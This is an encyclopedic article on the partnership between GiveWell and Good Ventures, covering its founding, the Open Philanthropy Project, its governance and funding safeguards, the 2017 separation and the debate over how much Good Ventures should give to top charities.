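# GiveWell's Partnership with Good Ventures, the Foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz

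## How GiveWell and Good Ventures came to work together, 2011–2012

GiveWell is an American nonprofit that studies charities and advises donors on which of them do the most good with additional money. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The two organizations have worked together since 2011. Good Ventures became the largest donor to GiveWell's recommended charities, and by 2018, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Giving in the Light of Reason*, it had supplied about 60 percent of the roughly $375 million that GiveWell had directed to them. A joint research project grew into a separate organization, now called Coefficient Giving, which advises Tuna and Moskovitz as well as other large donors. The partners have repeatedly had to decide how much of the couple's fortune should go to GiveWell's recommendations and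 how much to everything else.

### The adviser and the donors

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, former analysts at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, founded GiveWell in 2007. According to *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz* (Cha, 2014), Karnofsky had wanted to give away $5,000 of his own money but could find no way to compare what different charities achieved.

Four years later GiveWell was still tiny, with two founders and three full-time analysts. GiveWell (2012) reported expenses of $356,000 for 2011. Its main product was a short list of "top charities", the ones it considered best evidenced and most cost-effective. It judged itself largely by "money moved", the donations people made on its advice, which rose from about $1.5 million in 2010 to $5.3 million in 2011. GiveWell found that, excluding Good Ventures and one special fund, 55 donors who each gave $10,000 or more had supplied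 70 percent of the total. These donors most often worked in finance or technology, and most of their money came from people under fifty.

Readers of GiveWell's list gave whatever they liked, so GiveWell could not know whether a recommendation would bring a charity $1,000 or $1 million. It therefore had to pick charities that could use almost any sum well, which ruled out many good projects with a fixed cost. Karnofsky thought the resulting list suited people giving less than $1 million a year. Richer donors usually wanted to pay for whole projects at once, and GiveWell had little to offer them.

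Moskovitz helped start Facebook in 2004 and left in 2008 to found Asana, which makes software for organizing teamwork, but he kept 6 percent of Facebook. In *Charity on a grand scale*, Loomis (2011) valued that stake at $3 billion on paper. In December 2010 he and Tuna, then a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*, signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give at least half their wealth to charity. Moskovitz told Loomis that he would give almost all of his money to philanthropy, with perhaps $10 million set aside for each child he might have, and Cha reports that the couple wanted to return the bulk of it to society within their lifetimes. They had not yet chosen any causes, and in the letter that accompanied the pledge, *Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna*, Moskovitz (2010) wrote that they would begin to identify them over the next few years.

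### First contact

Moskovitz was busy at Asana, so Tuna took on the job and left the newspaper to do it full time. Most people she consulted told her to start from her passions. She wanted to do as much good as she could, whatever the field, so the advice didn't help her choose one. Then she read *The Life You Can Save*, a 2009 book by the philosopher Peter Singer, which argues that rich people have a duty to give and to give effectively. The book also describes GiveWell's work.

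A mutual friend introduced Tuna to Karnofsky, and the two met for Sunday brunch while he was visiting the San Francisco Bay Area. They talked about iodine deficiency, which can cause lasting harm to children's mental development. Adding iodine to salt prevents this very cheaply, and Tuna wondered afterward how many other problems were as neglected and as easy to fix. In *Our Story*, Moskovitz and Tuna describe the conversation as a turning point.

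The exact date when Tuna first met Karnofsky is uncertain. In *Guest post from Cari Tuna*, she wrote in December 2011 that they had met "about a year ago", while GiveWell has always given 2011 as the year of first contact. A meeting in the winter of 2010–11 would fit both. GiveWell's *Clear Fund Board of Directors Meeting Minutes for 4/11/2011* (2011), which carry the nonprofit's legal name, record Tuna's election to the board. At the same meeting, the board approved a $40,000 salary for Alexander Berger, a young employee who now runs Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures did not exist until the following month, according to Arrillaga-Andreessen and Murray (2015), who date its creation to May 2011 in *Good Ventures*.

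### GiveWell Labs

*Announcing GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, September 8, 2011) introduced a new arm of GiveWell's research that would consider any giving opportunity, in any field and of any form. GiveWell planned to spend about a quarter of its research time on it, and unnamed donors had promised at least $1 million for whatever projects it chose. Four days later, in *Why GiveWell Labs?*, Karnofsky (2011) explained that GiveWell hoped to find better opportunities than its existing method allowed and wanted to be useful to people who give seven-figure sums.

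GiveWell Labs was already nine months old when the partnership with Good Ventures was announced in June 2012. In May, Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, had reported on months of work to select causes for it. EA Forum's *Cari Tuna*, a reference page on a discussion site for effective altruists, says incorrectly that the partnership announcement led to the creation of Labs.

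Good Ventures was part of the reason GiveWell started Labs. In its review of the year, GiveWell explained that before 2011 it had known only one person likely to give $1 million or more if it found good enough opportunities. During 2011 it met several others, including Good Ventures, and it started Labs because research for such donors now seemed more feasible and more important. The formal partnership with Good Ventures came later. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview, Tuna says that she and Moskovitz partnered with GiveWell to create a separate project instead of hiring foundation staff. That is a fair description of what Labs became, but in September 2011 it was GiveWell's own program.

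### The first grants, and a year of interviews

Good Ventures announced its first large gifts to GiveWell's top charities on December 23, 2011. It gave $500,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets, and $250,000 to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which helps African governments treat children for parasitic worms. These were GiveWell's first and second choices that season. The $500,000 was almost a quarter of what the Against Malaria Foundation received through GiveWell in 2011, a little over $2 million.

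Tuna also planned gifts over the following months to six groups that GiveWell had named as "standout organizations":

- GiveDirectly, which hands cash to very poor households
- Innovations for Poverty Action, a research group
- KIPP Houston, a network of charter schools
- Nyaya Health, which provided medical care in rural Nepal
- Pratham, an Indian education charity
- the Small Enterprise Foundation, a South African microlender

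In the same month, Good Ventures gave GiveWell itself $50,000 for operating costs, about a seventh of what GiveWell spent that year. Good Ventures' *GiveWell* page calls this a "learning grant", meant to teach the foundation about an organization it found promising.

A year later, Tuna announced another $2 million for the top charities and explained why a foundation with billions behind it would follow a list written for individuals. In Good Ventures' *Year-End Grants to GiveWell's Top Charities* (2012), she agreed that a foundation should also fund riskier projects that ordinary donors cannot. But she believed that good done now compounds over time, and she thought the top charities might well achieve more per dollar than the riskier projects that a beginner like Good Ventures was picking. The grants would also help GiveWell, because charities would have more reason to cooperate with its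 researchers if large sums followed its advice. Her comparison with a beginner's picks implies that the case for the top charities could weaken as Good Ventures got better at finding alternatives.

In a comment on Tuna's December 2011 post, Eric Friedman asked whether she gave to anything outside GiveWell's list. She said she did, and that she was choosing grants to gain wide exposure to different fields and ways of working, from scientific research to direct services. She kept a list of possible causes, which grew to hundreds of entries, and by the end of 2014 she had interviewed several hundred people, including foundation heads, academics and charity staff. According to Karnofsky, she told GiveWell after a year of this that its values were the closest to her own, and that its research was at least as good as any she had seen from a foundation. Karnofsky was not a neutral source, but her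 conduct supports his account. *Facebook Fortune* (O'Neil, 2015) also describes her returning to GiveWell repeatedly in 2011 and 2012.

### The agreement of June 2012

On June 28, 2012, *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (Karnofsky, 2012) announced that the two organizations would "act as a single team" when looking for and vetting funding opportunities in areas that interested both. Karnofsky based the plan on shared values. Both organizations wanted to do as much good as possible for people anywhere in the world, would consider any cause, and wanted more openness and criticism in philanthropy.

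In areas where their work overlapped, the partners would keep one list of priorities and divide tasks by consensus to avoid duplicating work. Requests for money would go through a single process. If someone brought Tuna an idea in an area that GiveWell was managing, she would pass it to GiveWell rather than evaluate it herself.

Each side would also try to share confidential documents with the other if whoever had supplied them agreed. The partners were experimenting with joint screening and training of new staff, so a candidate might interview with both at once. Good Ventures made little use of this, and in November 2013 The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that it still had no paid staff. GiveWell also planned to move from New York to the Bay Area, partly because it was hard to coordinate from across the country. Some of this coordination had already begun. Nine days before the announcement,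 GiveWell had posted *David Carr, Strategic Planning and Policy Unit, Wellcome Trust* (2012), notes from a conversation that it and Good Ventures had held jointly with the Wellcome Trust, a large British funder of medical research.

GiveWell and Good Ventures remained separate legal entities, and Karnofsky was explicit that they had not merged. Tuna was president of Good Ventures, while Karnofsky and Hassenfeld were co-executive directors of GiveWell. Either organization could use its own resources to pursue something that did not interest the other. If they could not reach consensus, each would decide what to do with its own money and staff, with no arbiter or vote to settle the disagreement. Karnofsky wrote that no such deadlock had yet occurred.

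Formally, neither organization had any authority over the other's resources. Tuna's seat on GiveWell's board complicates this a little, because the board that elected her also approved GiveWell's budget and salaries. Either party could end the partnership, but doing so would have been harder for GiveWell, which had very few other donors on that scale, than for Good Ventures, which could have hired other researchers.

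### Why it might suit nonprofits, and what a reader objected

Karnofsky admitted that the arrangement was unusual. He wrote that this might be because it was a bad idea whose problems had yet to appear, so he had spelled out what would happen in a disagreement. He preferred an explanation based on how nonprofits differ from businesses. Two nonprofits with the same mission have no financial returns to divide, as businesses do, so they can manage what he called "teamwork without a single authority". He thought nonprofits often copied businesses in ways that made no sense for them, such as raising more money than their core work needed, keeping useful information secret and exaggerating their successes. Their reluctance to team up without merging might be another example, and he expected arrangements like his to become far more common.

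The argument depends heavily on how closely the partners agree. Two nonprofits have no profits to split, but they still have to divide staff time and grant money, and people who share a mission can differ sharply about both. Collaboration between nonprofits was also more common than Karnofsky supposed. Bradford Smith, a commenter on GiveWell's blog, agreed with the general point and directed others to a database of 671 cases. A funder and an adviser sharing a single list of priorities may still have been new.

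Most of the comments were congratulations. The only serious objection, from a reader whom Karnofsky addressed as Ryan, was to the promise not to do any work twice. Ryan thought that research results are hard to replicate partly because the original team does its analysis only once. He said that when economists work as consultants in lawsuits, different people do everything twice. He rated their analysis below that of academic development research, but said it contained far fewer mistakes and was much easier to reproduce. He suggested that GiveWell and Good Ventures might do better to evaluate opportunities independently and then compare their results.

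Karnofsky answered on July 3 that GiveWell's staff sometimes checked one another's work and, with more people, would do so more often, possibly even repeating whole pieces of work. But he wrote that the right way to do this was to set up teams specifically to replicate and check each other's work, which a single organization could do by itself.

This is partly reasonable, since two groups that happen to study the same charity will learn little unless somebody compares their findings. But GiveWell was nowhere near able to staff a second team. GiveWell (2013) reported five full-time employees and one part-time, when it had hoped for eight full-time. It also reported more thorough reviews of its main research, by its own staff before publication and by outsiders afterwards. Such reviews can catch errors in a finished analysis, but they are less likely to reveal that a different team, starting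 from scratch, would have picked different charities. Ryan thought the partners were giving up that second kind of check.

That autumn, GiveWell's board also discussed whether so large a partner would bend GiveWell's work to its own needs. Karnofsky (2012) wrote in *Recent Board Meeting on GiveWell’s Evolution* that GiveWell did not plan to become a consultant to Good Ventures or any other major donor. It would keep setting its own priorities, publishing its reasoning and finding enough good options for its existing audience, people who gave $250,000 a year or less. It also planned to write rules for dealing with major donors, so that outsiders could see what part any of them played in its research, but had not yet done so as of September 2012. By February 2013, GiveWell had finished moving to San Francisco, into an office that Tuna had offered it free of charge and that it shared with Good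 Ventures.

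## Joint research beyond the top charities, 2012–2017

GiveWell's evidence requirements for top charities excluded many kinds of work. A group that campaigns for better laws, for example, rarely does the same job often enough to build a record that outsiders can check. GiveWell Labs could recommend such a group anyway. Its staff looked for causes that were important, neglected by other funders and tractable, meaning that more money could make headway. Karnofsky (2017) wrote in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that the staff doing this work often aimed for large possible gains and were comfortable with "debatable judgment calls".

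Most foundations pick a field and stay in it. Karnofsky argued when he launched Labs that this was dangerous for a newcomer, because the choice of field might matter more than anything else and a newcomer could only guess. He admitted that specialists have the advantage of knowing the people in their field and learning from its failures. A funder that will consider anything may also give on a whim. He hoped to avoid this by consulting experts and other funders before each decision.

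By the fall of 2013, GiveWell had a list of nearly 100 causes it wanted to look into (GiveWell 2013). Its staff began with quick surveys, called shallow investigations, and studied some causes at medium depth. Karnofsky's *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)* announced that the partners were ready for "deep dives".

### The Pew grant

GiveWell became interested in American criminal justice reform because policy generalists had told its staff that the cause was unusually promising. GiveWell's *Criminal Justice Reform* (2014) explains that state budgets were tight, crime was falling, and conservatives were taking up an issue that progressives had long supported. More than two dozen states had already passed reforms with help from the public safety performance project of the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large American nonprofit. Pew's staff analyze what is driving a state's prison population,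 help a bipartisan group of officials draft changes, and then help pass the bill.

GiveWell spoke with the project's director, Adam Gelb, in August 2013. Over the following year, according to GiveWell (2014), its staff met with Pew in Washington, interviewed two policymakers who had worked with the project, and checked the model behind the project's forecast for Arkansas. They also compared states that Pew had helped with states that it had not. Prison growth had stalled or reversed in many of the other states too, which made Pew's effect harder to establish. GiveWell concluded that Pew had probably made reform more likely or better in at least several states, but was quite uncertain how much difference it had made.

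GiveWell then made a rough estimate of the cost of preventing each year of imprisonment. The states that Pew had helped held 780,000 prisoners at their peak, and Pew forecast that its reforms would cut prison populations by about 11 percent. If the effect lasted ten years and Pew deserved all the credit, that came to 858,000 fewer years spent in prison. Pew and the federal government had spent at most $25 million on the work, or about $29 for each year avoided. GiveWell used the estimate only to check that the grant could plausibly compete with its top charities.

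The partners announced the grant in July 2014 in GiveWell's *Partnership with The Pew Charitable Trusts* (2014). Good Ventures would pay $3 million over two years, less than a quarter of the project's budget. The partners wanted to learn how policy work is done and to build a relationship with Pew as a whole. In return for Pew's cooperation, GiveWell agreed to a review process for its public updates on the project, and to publish fewer of them because the reviews would take so long.

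Good Ventures did not renew the grant when it ran out in July 2016. Open Philanthropy's *May 2017 Update on Grant to Pew Charitable Trusts* (2017) attributes the decision largely to a new strategy under Chloe Cockburn, a specialist who by then led the criminal justice work. About half the money had supported Pew's national research and publicity, which the 2014 estimate had assumed to be as cost-effective as its work in the states. The other half had increased the effect of reforms in five states by about 10 percent, and these states had fewer prisoners than the earlier average. On the new figures, $1.5 million had prevented about 10,400 years of imprisonment, at roughly $144 per year, five times the cost estimated in 2014.

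Pew objected that the calculation left out work in other states. The new method was still better, because the 2014 estimate averaged over everything Pew had done, while a donor needs to know what the next $3 million will change. Open Philanthropy also found that it had learned most of what it would learn from Pew before it paid out any money, which weakens the case for making a grant mainly to learn.

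### A new name and more causes

In August 2014 the partners renamed GiveWell Labs the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that they wanted a name that did not belong to either partner and that would distance the project from GiveWell's work on evidence-backed charities. The project was still "only a brand", not a separate legal entity.

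Besides criminal justice, the project came to fund scientific research, pandemic preparedness, and work on potential risks from advanced AI. The website that carries Karnofsky's announcement lists all three as focus areas. The project also recommended funding housing advocacy and investing in Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based meat.

### Who paid, who owned and who decided

GiveWell's *The Open Philanthropy Project* (2015), a paper for its June 2015 board meeting, described the arrangement. GiveWell employed all the project's staff and paid its bills. Good Ventures then gave GiveWell enough to cover 50 percent of the project's operating costs and 20 percent of the cost of GiveWell's other work. Grants to outside organizations, such as the $3 million for Pew, were separate.

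Suppose GiveWell spends $1 million a year on its top charities work. The table shows what Good Ventures would owe if the project cost the same amount or three times as much.

| Top charities work | Open Philanthropy Project | Good Ventures pays | Share of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $200,000 + $500,000 = $700,000 | 35% |
| $1 million | $3 million | $200,000 + $1,500,000 = $1,700,000 | 42.5% |

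As the project grew, Good Ventures came closer to paying half of GiveWell's total costs. The value of GiveWell's free office space counted toward these sums, so if the space was worth $100,000, the $700,000 in the first row would become $600,000 in cash. Good Ventures paid separately for its own preferences, such as a better location or nicer furniture than GiveWell would have chosen.

Karnofsky ran the project day to day. Tuna was on its leadership team and decided whether to approve each grant, passing the largest to her grants team or board. Good Ventures' *Our structure and leadership* lists three board members: Tuna, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ Capital.

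If the two organizations had split up in 2015, GiveWell would have kept the researchers and Good Ventures would have kept the project's name, which it had applied to trademark. Good Ventures also owned the web address. GiveWell owned the design of a new website then under construction, and the two shared the copyright in what they wrote.

### Dependence on one funder

Tuna was president of Good Ventures and a director of GiveWell. She was also GiveWell's treasurer, according to a roster that GiveWell (2015) prepared for the same June meeting. GiveWell had signed a memorandum with Good Ventures about their joint project, but in the papers for that meeting it told its board that it had "no noteworthy partnerships", which may have been true in a narrow legal sense.

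In September 2013, GiveWell's *Balancing support from Good Ventures vs. individuals* gave two reasons to limit Good Ventures' funding of GiveWell's own operations. If Good Ventures paid for too much and the two fell out, GiveWell would have to shrink, and that prospect would make it hard for GiveWell to stay independent. GiveWell would also have less reason to serve large numbers of individual donors. It therefore planned to raise about 80 percent of its core budget from other sources. A commenter, Jonathan Kaufelt, suggested that Good Ventures could instead promise several years of funding after any breakup, a kind of "palimony". GiveWell replied that this would only partly solve the first problem, would not address the second, and would cost Good Ventures much more.

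The cap held Good Ventures' core support to $240,000 in a year when GiveWell expected to spend $350,000 more than it took in. GiveWell later applied a 20 percent limit to other donors as well. Its *Resolutions for Board Vote* shows that in 2020 GiveWell set aside $1,654,307 of one person's gift for grants because the gift was too large.

But the cap covered only part of what Good Ventures paid. In November 2013 Good Ventures gave GiveWell another $675,000 for research costs, almost three times the capped amount. GiveWell reasoned that it could stop hiring outside consultants if the money stopped, whereas losing its own staff would do lasting damage. That argument was harder to make in 2015, when GiveWell raised the limit to 50 percent for the Open Philanthropy Project. The project then accounted for about half of GiveWell's operating expenses, and most of those were salaries. GiveWell's *Change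 in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* (2015) cites the project's growth but does not explain why 50 percent was safe. That year GiveWell planned to ask Good Ventures for about $1.2 million, according to its *Explanation of change in our request for funding from Good Ventures*.

The cap also did not apply to Good Ventures' gifts to GiveWell's recommended charities. GiveWell judged its success largely by such gifts, so Good Ventures would have had great influence even if it had paid nothing toward salaries.

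A second safeguard limited the staff time that GiveWell could spend on Good Ventures' own tasks. A policy that the board approved in March 2013 allowed up to 20 hours a week, including up to 10 from GiveWell's two executive directors (GiveWell 2013). Interviewing Good Ventures' job candidates and editing its website counted toward the limit. Work that GiveWell would have considered a high priority anyway did not, and GiveWell decided which work counted. Although the policy could stop Good Ventures from using GiveWell's staff as its own, GiveWell's priorities could still drift toward what Good Ventures wanted to fund.

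GiveWell loosened its rules on sharing confidential information. In an early version of its published policy on the relationship, GiveWell said that staff would share it with the other organization on a "need-to-know basis". GiveWell had removed that phrase by May 2016.

The third safeguard was recusal. GiveWell's *Conflict of Interest Policy for Board Members, Officers, and Key Persons*, adopted in February 2017, requires directors with a conflict of interest to disclose it in writing, leave the room during the discussion and not vote. All directors must also fill out a questionnaire every year. The first questionnaires after the separation revealed past Open Philanthropy transactions with actual or apparent conflicts, which the board reviewed only afterward. The details are blacked out in GiveWell's *Minutes for the October 30, 2017 Meeting of The Clear Fund* (2017).

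Recusal works for a particular contract or payment, but it does much less about a conflict built into the ordinary work of advising a major donor. Benjamin Ross Hoffman, a critic of GiveWell, made this point in the blog post *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism, part 6*. He thought that GiveWell should not advise Good Ventures on the size of its grants with the foundation's interests in mind, and that such advice should come from elsewhere, perhaps Open Philanthropy.

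### The separation of 2017

By 2016 most staff worked on either GiveWell's recommendations or the Open Philanthropy Project, but not both. Karnofsky wrote that if the two groups had met for the first time in 2017, they would not have chosen to merge. The association with GiveWell had led some people to misunderstand what the project would fund, and the project's more debatable grants might hurt GiveWell's reputation for careful, uncontroversial work. Separate finances would also let donors support one without the other.

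The new organization became a limited liability company rather than a charity. This meant giving up a tax deduction on its operating costs, but it left the staff freer to recommend investments and even political contributions. Neither Karnofsky nor GiveWell listed GiveWell's dependence on Good Ventures among the reasons for the split. The split did reduce that dependence, because GiveWell's budget no longer included the work for which Good Ventures paid the larger share.

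GiveWell was selling part of itself to a company that three of its directors would help run. Tuna would also fund the company, Karnofsky would work for it and Hassenfeld would advise it. GiveWell excluded all three from the discussions and votes on the sale, and four other directors negotiated the terms with help from outside lawyers and a valuation firm. On April 25, 2017, the directors without conflicts unanimously approved a price of $2.65 million. They relied on the valuation because the buyer had been set up for this purchase and there was no market price. GiveWell usually publishes recordings of its board meetings, but it did not record this one, citing confidentiality, and published detailed minutes instead.

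The separation took effect on June 1. Fifteen employees, including Karnofsky, moved to the new company, and Hassenfeld became GiveWell's sole executive director. The two organizations kept sharing an office, and about nine other GiveWell employees went on doing some work for Open Philanthropy.

Two years later GiveWell cut its board from eight directors to five. Reich (2019), a Stanford professor who had helped negotiate the sale, resigned and complained that board meetings were too often "nothing more than the performance of meeting legal obligations". In another resignation letter, which GiveWell (2019) also published, Brigid Slipka praised the 20 percent cap but objected to a board on which two of the five members were the founders and a third was the main funder. Hassenfeld answered that a smaller board would be more focused and engaged.

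The critics had a strong point. GiveWell's *Changes in Board Membership (April 2019)* lists the five remaining directors as Tuna, Karnofsky, Hassenfeld, Tim Ogden and Julia Wise. The three people GiveWell had excluded from the 2017 vote were now a majority of the board, so only two directors could have voted on a similar sale.

The board later changed again. As of May 2025, GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* (2013) listed Norma Altshuler, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, as a director. According to GiveWell (2017), as of December 2025 Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, still sat on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld sat on Coefficient Giving's. GiveWell still capped operating support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures at 20 percent of its operating expenses.

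## How much to give to the top charities: the answers of 2015 and 2016

Every fall GiveWell had to advise Good Ventures on how much to give to the top charities. The question mattered less in 2014, when the three top charities other than GiveDirectly could use only about $18 million more combined. A year later, according to GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015), those three could use more than $100 million and GiveDirectly more than $80 million. Good Ventures could have paid for all of it, but GiveWell recommended that it give $44.4 million and leave the rest to individual donors, who were likely to give about $15 million that season.

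### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell had described the underlying problem in late 2014 in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*. Suppose Alice and Bob both like a charity that can use another $100,000, and each is willing to give the full amount. If Alice learns that Bob plans to give, she does better to keep her money for something else, and the same goes for Bob. Each therefore has a reason to hide their plans and wait for the other to give. GiveWell thought the two should be honest with each other and give $50,000 each.

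In one case that season, a donor privately told GiveWell's staff about a plan to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. GiveWell thought the charity should raise at most $6.3 million in total, while the donor favored a limit of $8.3 million. If GiveWell had kept to its target by sending $1 million of other people's money elsewhere, the donor's gift would have added nothing to the charity's total. If the donor had kept quiet until the season was over, the charity would have raised $7.3 million. They settled on $6.8 million, midway between $6.3 million and $7.3 million, so the donor's gift added $500,000.

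Good Ventures posed the same problem on a larger scale, because in 2014 it was giving slightly more than GiveWell expected from all individual donors combined. If it had waited until the end of the season and brought every charity to exactly GiveWell's target, an individual's choice of charity would hardly have mattered, since a dollar given to one would have freed a dollar of Good Ventures' money for another. Good Ventures had therefore agreed to announce its grants before the season began.

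Michelle Hutchinson, a commenter on GiveWell's blog, suggested a more cooperative solution in which Alice fills the gap alone and the two decide together where Bob's money would do the most good. This requires Alice and Bob to have similar values. Karnofsky later wrote that many donors he had spoken to were uncomfortable with some of the Open Philanthropy Project's more debatable grants, so they would not have been happy to free up Good Ventures' money for such grants.

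### A budget and a benchmark

GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) set out two tests for any grant. The first was a yearly budget of 5 percent of the capital Tuna and Moskovitz had available to give. American law requires private foundations to pay out at least that share, but the rule did not apply to most of the couple's money, which was still personal wealth. Five percent was also roughly what their investments might earn after inflation, so giving at that rate would leave the capital about the same size. GiveWell expected to raise the percentage as the Open Philanthropy Project got better at finding grants, because the couple wanted to give away nearly everything in their lifetimes.

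In practice the budget did not limit the gifts to top charities. Jamie Cassidy, another commenter, calculated that 5 percent of a fortune of at least $5 billion came to $250 million, more than five times what GiveWell recommended.

The second test compared each grant with giving the same sum to some of the poorest people in the world. Cash transfers could absorb very large amounts of money for decades, so GiveWell saw little reason to fund anything that did less good. It estimated that bed nets from the Against Malaria Foundation and treatments from the Deworm the World Initiative did about ten times as much good per dollar as cash, and that the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative did about five times as much.

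The benchmark was much harder to meet for grants that helped Americans. GiveWell assumed that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, which makes the value of an extra dollar inversely proportional to the income of the person who gets it. The average American's income was about 100 times what a GiveDirectly recipient consumed in a year. A grant to help Americans therefore had to produce more than $100 of benefits for each dollar spent. GiveWell warned against taking such comparisons too literally and relaxed the standard for early grants in fields it was still learning about.

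The bed net and deworming charities comfortably passed both tests. GiveWell still advised Good Ventures against funding them fully, because if Good Ventures paid for everything, GiveWell would have to stop recommending these charities to the public. That could cost them tens of millions of dollars from individuals in the short run, and GiveWell thought individual giving could grow greatly.

### Where an extra dollar goes

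GiveWell considered three ways for Good Ventures to respond to other donors. Suppose a charity has a funding gap of $10 million and individuals give it $4 million.

| Approach | Good Ventures gives | Charity receives | If an individual gives $1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging: fill whatever gap individuals leave | $6 million | $10 million | Good Ventures gives $1 less, and the charity gains nothing |
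| Matching: give as much as individuals do | $4 million | $8 million | Good Ventures gives $1 more, and the charity gains $2 |
| Splitting: pay half the gap, whatever others do | $5 million | $9 million | Good Ventures gives the same, and the charity gains $1 |

Under funging, Good Ventures always fills the charity's funding gap, but donors who understand this have no reason to give to the charity. GiveWell suspected that most donors would not notice, but it did not want to make recommendations that appealed only to people who misunderstood them. Good Ventures can spend the dollar it saves on something else, so the individual's dollar is not wasted, but the saved dollar may go to a cause the individual would never have chosen.

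Matching gives individuals more reason to donate, but it ties Good Ventures' grants to their choices, so a strong charity that individual donors overlook gets nothing from Good Ventures either.

GiveWell chose splitting, even though it could leave good work unfunded. It set Good Ventures' share at 50 percent partly because that was an obviously round number. If GiveWell had based the share on a forecast of what individuals would give, Good Ventures would still have been responding to their decisions.

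### The formula of 2015

GiveWell also wanted Good Ventures to fill the most valuable funding gaps completely. It called the total of these "must-fund" gaps X, and the total of all gaps that clearly beat cash transfers and suited individual donors Y. GiveWell recommended that Good Ventures give X or half of Y, whichever was greater.

X came to $24.9 million. Most of this would help charities develop, for example by letting the Against Malaria Foundation and Deworm the World enter new countries. The rest would ensure that each top charity got at least $1 million, to give other organizations a reason to try to qualify.

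To find Y, GiveWell ranked the charities' funding gaps and added up the first eight, which came to $76.8 million. It then added half of the ninth, a $24 million gap at the Against Malaria Foundation:

Y = $76.8 million + $12 million = $88.8 million

Half of Y was $44.4 million. This was more than X, so it became the recommendation.

Good Ventures was then to fill the gaps in order of rank until the money ran out. This gave $22.8 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, $10.8 million to Deworm the World, $9.8 million to GiveDirectly and $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. GiveDirectly's share was relatively large for a charity whose program was the benchmark, because GiveWell put a high value on helping it grow.

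Cassidy thought that Good Ventures should pay all of X and then half of whatever remained in Y:

$24.9 million + ($88.8 million − $24.9 million) ÷ 2 = $56.85 million

Karnofsky replied in the comments that, in the long run, he wanted individuals to cover half of a pool that included the must-fund gaps. He added that Cassidy's formula would sometimes leave individuals too little to fund. This second objection did not apply in 2015, when the formula would have left them about $32 million, more than twice what GiveWell expected them to give.

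Cassidy also called it a terrible waste to leave such good opportunities without money. Karnofsky disagreed, because Good Ventures would spend the money later. His best guess was that the top charities were better than whatever Good Ventures would find, but he was very unsure and thought the loss per dollar was small.

### Does splitting really avoid funging?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who also advised the Open Philanthropy Project, pointed out that the promise of splitting holds only within one season. Hoffman took up the point in the first part of his series on GiveWell. If a charity does not fill its gap this year, some of the need may remain next year, when Good Ventures calculates its half again. Suppose the whole unmet need carries over. An individual who gives an extra $1 now makes next year's gap $1 smaller, which reduces Good Ventures' half by $0.50 that year and by another $0.25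 the year after. After three rounds, the charity has gained only about $0.12 from the original dollar.

In practice, some needs lapse. For example, a government may run a bed net campaign with fewer nets, and the chance to protect the families left out that season is gone. If half the unmet need lapses every year, the individual's dollar still adds about 67 cents in the long run.

GiveWell had partly anticipated this in 2014, when it wrote that a gift might lead Good Ventures to give less the next year. It considered the link very indirect because circumstances changed so much from year to year. That answer was reasonable while Good Ventures gave in round numbers, but it was weaker in 2015, when a formula tied Good Ventures' total directly to the size of the gaps. Shulman was right that GiveWell should have estimated how much of each gap carried over before it told donors that splitting avoided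 funging.

The following spring, Karnofsky sought advice from an economist at Pennsylvania State University, and GiveWell published a record of their discussion as *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016). Ali had not come across splitting before but found it defensible, since it gave individuals a clear target without the need to negotiate with each of them. He also thought the worry about funging was sound. In experiments, people respond slowly when an institution changes their incentives, but their behavior gradually moves toward what theory predicts.

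They also discussed a compromise in which Good Ventures would pay half of each gap, wait for individuals to give, and then fill, say, half of what was left. An extra dollar from an individual would then add 50 cents to what the charity received that season. Shulman found the same discount after one year of ordinary splitting, but under the compromise donors would know about it in advance.

### Hoffman's dilemma

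Hoffman objected to partial funding altogether. In early 2017, a few months before the Open Philanthropy Project became independent, he summarized his case in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*. He thought people defended the policy by switching between justifications that could not all be true.

He set out his main argument, a dilemma, in the second part of the series. If Good Ventures' other uses for its money were better than the top charities, it should give the top charities nothing, or at least cut its gifts until the two were equally good. If its other uses were worse, it should fill the charities' funding gaps. In his view, paying half made sense only if Good Ventures treated other donors as opponents in a negotiation, and GiveWell could hardly be a neutral adviser to the public while it took one side.

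Hoffman was also less worried than GiveWell about displacing individual donors. He expected people who would have given to the Against Malaria Foundation to find something else worthwhile, because they care about doing good. And if Good Ventures owed only a fair share, he thought 50 percent was far too low. In the third part he assumed that Good Ventures could spend $10 billion over 20 years, or $500 million a year. Other donors had given about $40 million through GiveWell in 2015, which made Good Ventures' share about 93 percent.

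Karnofsky replied in the comments when Hoffman posted *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* on the EA Forum. He denied that GiveWell had treated donors as opponents. He said that it couldn't talk with so many people, so it had tried to approximate the deal they would have reached in a friendly conversation. He argued that a share based on what individuals currently gave would have discouraged them from giving more, and he thought 50 percent was within the range of what might be fair in the long run. He also said that he had little time in 2015 and feared that a promise of full funding would be hard to take back.

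He answered the dilemma by considering the combined effect of Good Ventures' money and other donors' money. If Good Ventures had filled the funding gaps, its money would have done slightly more good than if saved, but the money of the donors it displaced would have done less. He guessed that the second effect was larger.

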